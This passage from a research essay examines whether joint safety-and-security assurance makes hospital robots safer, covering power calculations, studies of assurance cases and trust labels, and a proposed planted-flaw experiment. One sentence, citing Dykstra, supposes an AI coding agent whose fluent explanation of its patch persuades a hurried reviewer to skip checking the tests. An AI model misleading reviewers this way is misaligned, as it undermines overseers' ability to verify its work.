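7.85 × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

years of operation in each group. If joint assurance halved the robots' harmful contacts from 0.4 to 0.2 a year, that comes to about 118 fleet-years per group, or 24 hospitals for five years. A study of that size would be expensive but possible. If it halved the yearly chance of a compromised update from 1% to 0.5%, the figure would be about 4,700 fleet-years, or 470 hospitals for ten years, and the attackers would have changed their methods long before the study ended.

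Habli and colleagues suggest studying the intermediate steps by which a safety case is supposed to make a system safer. In their example, writing a structured argument for aircraft software would help engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards, which would lead to fewer software-related safety events over the next five years. Researchers could measure engineers' understanding with surveys, interviews and observation, and compare it with what engineers learn from keeping a hazard log or following the aviation software standard DO-178C.

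They hypothesize that a clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference for rule-based software that brakes the wheels of a piloted airliner, but might reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. The hospital's robots are closer to the second case. If the same reasoning holds for joint assurance, a study of familiar equipment could find no benefit even if joint assurance helps with learned components.

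### Better judgements by assessors

Researchers have mostly studied how practitioners feel about assurance cases, which is easier than studying whether assessors accept sound systems and reject flawed ones. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they decide whether to be confident in a case. The barriers to using formal methods for this included extra work and subjectivity. An earlier study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), is based on interviews with nine practitioners. Interviews like these help identify obstacles, but to learn whether practitioners' confidence was justified, researchers would have to give them systems with known flaws.

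Rushby (2017) discusses a NASA review in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case and found that all 12 could produce implausible answers. If a manufacturer multiplied 95% confidence in safety by 90% confidence in security and reported 85.5% for the joint case, the result would depend on two numbers that may already be unsound, as well as on the manufacturer's own way of combining them.

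The most encouraging result comes from Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2026), who built an assurance case for one system by eliminative argumentation, in which engineers list the doubts about a claim and try to remove each one. They identified doubts that their source documents did not spell out, which is the kind of help an assessor needs. But no second group looked for doubts in another way, so the result could be due to the method or to the people using it. Four of those involved had considerable experience of assurance cases, and three of the four work for a company that specialises in them.

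It may also matter who does the hard thinking. In slides for a talk about using AI in assurance, Bloomfield (2025) asks why he preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. He then distinguishes engineers who produce a good case because they struggled with it from those who produce one despite the struggle. If the struggle helps, using a language model to write a tidier document could remove the benefit. Habli and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system. The benefit of joint assurance might likewise come almost entirely from the meeting where somebody asks whether the update server can reach the scanner, rather than from the diagram the teams draw afterwards.

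Neither these studies nor the case studies of the Safety-Security Assurance Framework gave the same systems to joint and separate teams and compared what they found. Habli and colleagues list a lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases of any kind. A controlled comparison of joint and separate assurance may exist, but for now the claim that joint teams find more flaws rests on case studies and on reasoning about how the disciplines interact.

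### More willing users

Patients and nurses will see at most a label or short statement that somebody has checked the robots, not the assurance case itself. Most experiments on assurance and trust have tested how people respond to labels of this sort, so they again cover only one of the three fields.

The results conflict. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss census. Labels raised trust and willingness to use the AI, and did so more in high-stakes scenarios, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval, than in low-stakes ones, such as music preferences and route planning. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Participants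 wanted a seal for formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a stated property) more than any other, although they understood it least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether such a proof would change what people do. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. Each participant got one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI certified by TÜV (a German inspection body best known for checking cars), an AI mathematically proven to work correctly, or a certified human.

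| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Sense of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | 3.25 |

Trust and investment did not differ statistically significantly among the three AI advisers. The result for trust is fairly firm. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the proof changed trust by between −0.34 and +0.10 points, so any increase was small. The result for investment is much less certain because the amounts varied widely. The proof could have led people to invest anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. Participants also read in the description of the certified AI that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, which may have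 weakened the effect.

More worryingly, the last column shows that people given the verified adviser felt significantly surer that they knew how it worked than people given the adviser with no assurance. Those given the verified adviser had read only a few sentences about a proof. A nurse who felt equally sure of how a robot worked might stop watching it closely.

Participants also learned whether five years of imaginary investment had gained 10% a year or lost 3%. This affected their trust much more than the adviser's credentials had. If trust in the robots works the same way, a year without collisions will increase the nurses' trust more than any certificate, but they could lose that trust if a robot bruises one patient.

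People's stated preferences are a poor guide to how they respond. Tausch and colleagues cite an analysis by Todd and Seay (2020), in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. Yet certification made no clear difference to trust in Tausch and colleagues' own experiment. One proposed explanation is a "tipping point", above which people already trust a system enough that a label adds nothing. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, describes labels as also doing little for systems that people hardly trust at all. If labels mainly affect trust between these extremes, that could reconcile some of the conflicting results, but researchers would need to predict which systems fall in that range.

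A label may even reduce trust. In an online experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical?* found that people who were sceptical about website seals mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. If hospital staff already suspect that the robots are there to save money, some will probably see a safety seal as part of the sales pitch.

Warning labels have a similar limitation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 participants, who used an AI that flattered them or told them what they wanted to hear. The stronger labels, which disclosed this tendency, lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, less than the 0.15 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. They had limited effect on how far people followed the AI's advice, so people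 can report less trust and still be influenced almost as much. A sign telling visitors that robots may miss people in dim light would be a poor substitute for slowing the robots down in the evening.

Making people more willing to rely on a system is the wrong goal if the system is unsafe. The National Academies explicitly decline to urge the public to trust safety-critical machine learning broadly, and describe building trust as informing people of its risks and benefits. A better measure for the hospital would be whether staff rely more on a sound robot than on a flawed one.

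### Cost, bias and lost independence

The simplest objection to joint assurance is that it takes money and people away from work that would do more for safety. Viger and colleagues found that the cost and time needed for their case were negligible compared with the effort of developing the system. That eases the concern about the total budget, but a shortage of specialists may still be a problem. If the robots' two security engineers work 440 days a year between them and the joint case needs 44, it takes a tenth of their time, even if it is a small share of the company's spending.

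Most of that time would probably go on collecting evidence. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), a case study of an IT service, participants new to assurance cases needed only about an hour's lecture on the notation. Collecting evidence was the hardest part, partly because the developers and operators had not prepared any, even for claims they had made themselves. A company could reasonably consider this effort worthwhile, because it should have had evidence for those claims anyway.

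Confirmation bias is a harder criticism to answer. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for reasons to agree, and Nancy Leveson, who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has argued that safety cases can do harm for this reason even if they cost nothing. Habli and colleagues accept this criticism as credible, though they reject some others as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. The usual reply is to make people search for defeaters or write a counter-case. Viger and colleagues' result suggests that the search turns up real doubts, but nobody has shown that it removes the bias. A company could also list only the doubts it knows it can answer.

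Joint work could increase or reduce the bias. A security engineer who has never believed the scanner is independent may question an assumption that every safety engineer takes for granted. But after six months in the same office, the security engineer may take it for granted too.

People could also come to trust a system more because of its assurance paperwork, even if the paperwork improved nothing. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of a seal covering a website's business and security practices. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products, although it did not cover product quality. A hospital could make the same mistake by reading "jointly assured" as a promise that the robots will never hit anyone.

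Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that attackers can also exploit the gap between a piece of evidence and the claims people take it to support. For example, an AI coding agent might write a fluent explanation of why its patch is safe, and a hurried reviewer might accept the explanation instead of checking the tests. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. But it suggests a useful way to answer the objection, by letting people see both what has been established and what has not. The hospital's list of residual risks does this.

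Merging the teams could also make their checks less independent. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires more independent checking where failure would be worse. By Rushby's count, it requires independence for 33 of 71 objectives (46%) for the most critical software and 5 of 26 (19%) at the least demanding level he lists. Separate teams with synchronisation points keep much of that independence. An experiment could test whether they also find as many shared flaws as a merged team.

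### An experiment with planted flaws

In the experiment, separate and joint teams would examine the same systems, in which the researchers have hidden flaws that cross the disciplines. These might include a fallback program that arrives through the same update server as the software it replaces, an intrusion response that stops a robot in the doors of an operating theatre, or accuracy results from before engineers retrained a detector to resist an attack.

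Each team would have two safety engineers and two security engineers, and would be assigned at random to one of three arrangements. In the first, the safety pair and the security pair would work apart and write separate reports. In the second, the pairs would work apart but meet at synchronisation points. In the third, all four would work together. Everyone would get the same total hours, including meetings, because otherwise the joint teams might do better simply by spending longer on the problem.

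When the safety and security reports each describe part of a flaw, scorers should count it as found only if a project manager who reads both reports can connect the parts. For example, a safety pair might write that a robot could stop too late, and a security pair that someone could change a setting from the server, without either pair seeing that the setting is the stopping distance. The scorers should not know which arrangement produced the reports.

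Suppose separate teams detect 50% of the flaws and joint teams detect 70%. For 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real, the number of independent flaw judgements needed in each group is about

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / 0.2² ≈ 93,

where 0.6 is the average of the two detection rates. One judgement is one team finding or missing one flaw.

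If ten teams each look for ten flaws, their 100 judgements are not independent. A team that includes a good network engineer will probably find several of the network flaws, and a team that misreads the control diagram at the start may miss most of them. Ten results from one team therefore provide less evidence about joint working in general than ten results from ten different teams.

Statisticians express this as a correlation, where 0 means that two results from the same team are no more alike than results from different teams, and 1 means that each team finds every flaw or none. With *m* flaws per team and a correlation of *r*, the researchers must multiply the 93 judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten flaws and a correlation of 0.1, they need 93 × 1.9, or about 177 judgements, which requires 18 teams.

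| Flaws per team | Teams per group at correlation 0 | At 0.1 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 | 27 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 35 |
| 20 | 5 | 14 | 32 |

Each additional planted flaw helps less than the last. At a correlation of 0.3, the researchers would need at least 28 teams in each group even if they planted hundreds of flaws. They should estimate the actual correlation in a pilot. They would also want flaws of many kinds, since a result from ten similar flaws might not hold for other kinds.

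The experiment needs 216 engineers with 18 teams in each of three groups, or 420 with 35 in each. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would ever pay to assure a real product twice, so the systems would have to be small enough to examine in a few days. They also warn that controlling the setting can make results less credible. A three-day exercise leaves out budget cuts, staff turnover and the slow growth of shared assumptions, so researchers should also observe companies that already use each arrangement.

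The same exercise could show whether joint work helps assessors. Independent assessors would receive the teams' finished cases and decide which systems to accept. The researchers would have repaired the flaws in some systems and left a dangerous flaw in others. If assessors accepted flawed systems more often when the case was joint and well written, that would be direct evidence that persuasive paperwork had misled them. Hospital staff could then read a short summary of each case and supervise the robots in a simulator. The researchers would measure whether the staff watched the flawed robots more closely than the sound ones.

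Dykstra proposes two measurements that would suit the period after the first review. The first, evidence linkage, could be the share of randomly chosen claims that a reader can trace to evidence they can inspect. To measure the second, invalidation latency, the researchers would make an unannounced change to a component so that some of the evidence no longer applied, then time how long the team took to mark the affected claims as doubtful.

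The experiment should also include ordinary flaws that belong to only one discipline, because joint working could make people worse at finding those. Suppose a system has 10 flaws that cross the disciplines and 30 that don't. Separate teams find 50% of the first kind and 80% of the second, for a total of 29. Merged teams find 70% of each, for a total of 28. The merged teams would find 7 of the cross-discipline flaws the experiment set out to study, instead of 5, but miss one more flaw overall. The manufacturer would then have to look at which of the missed flaws could injure somebody.
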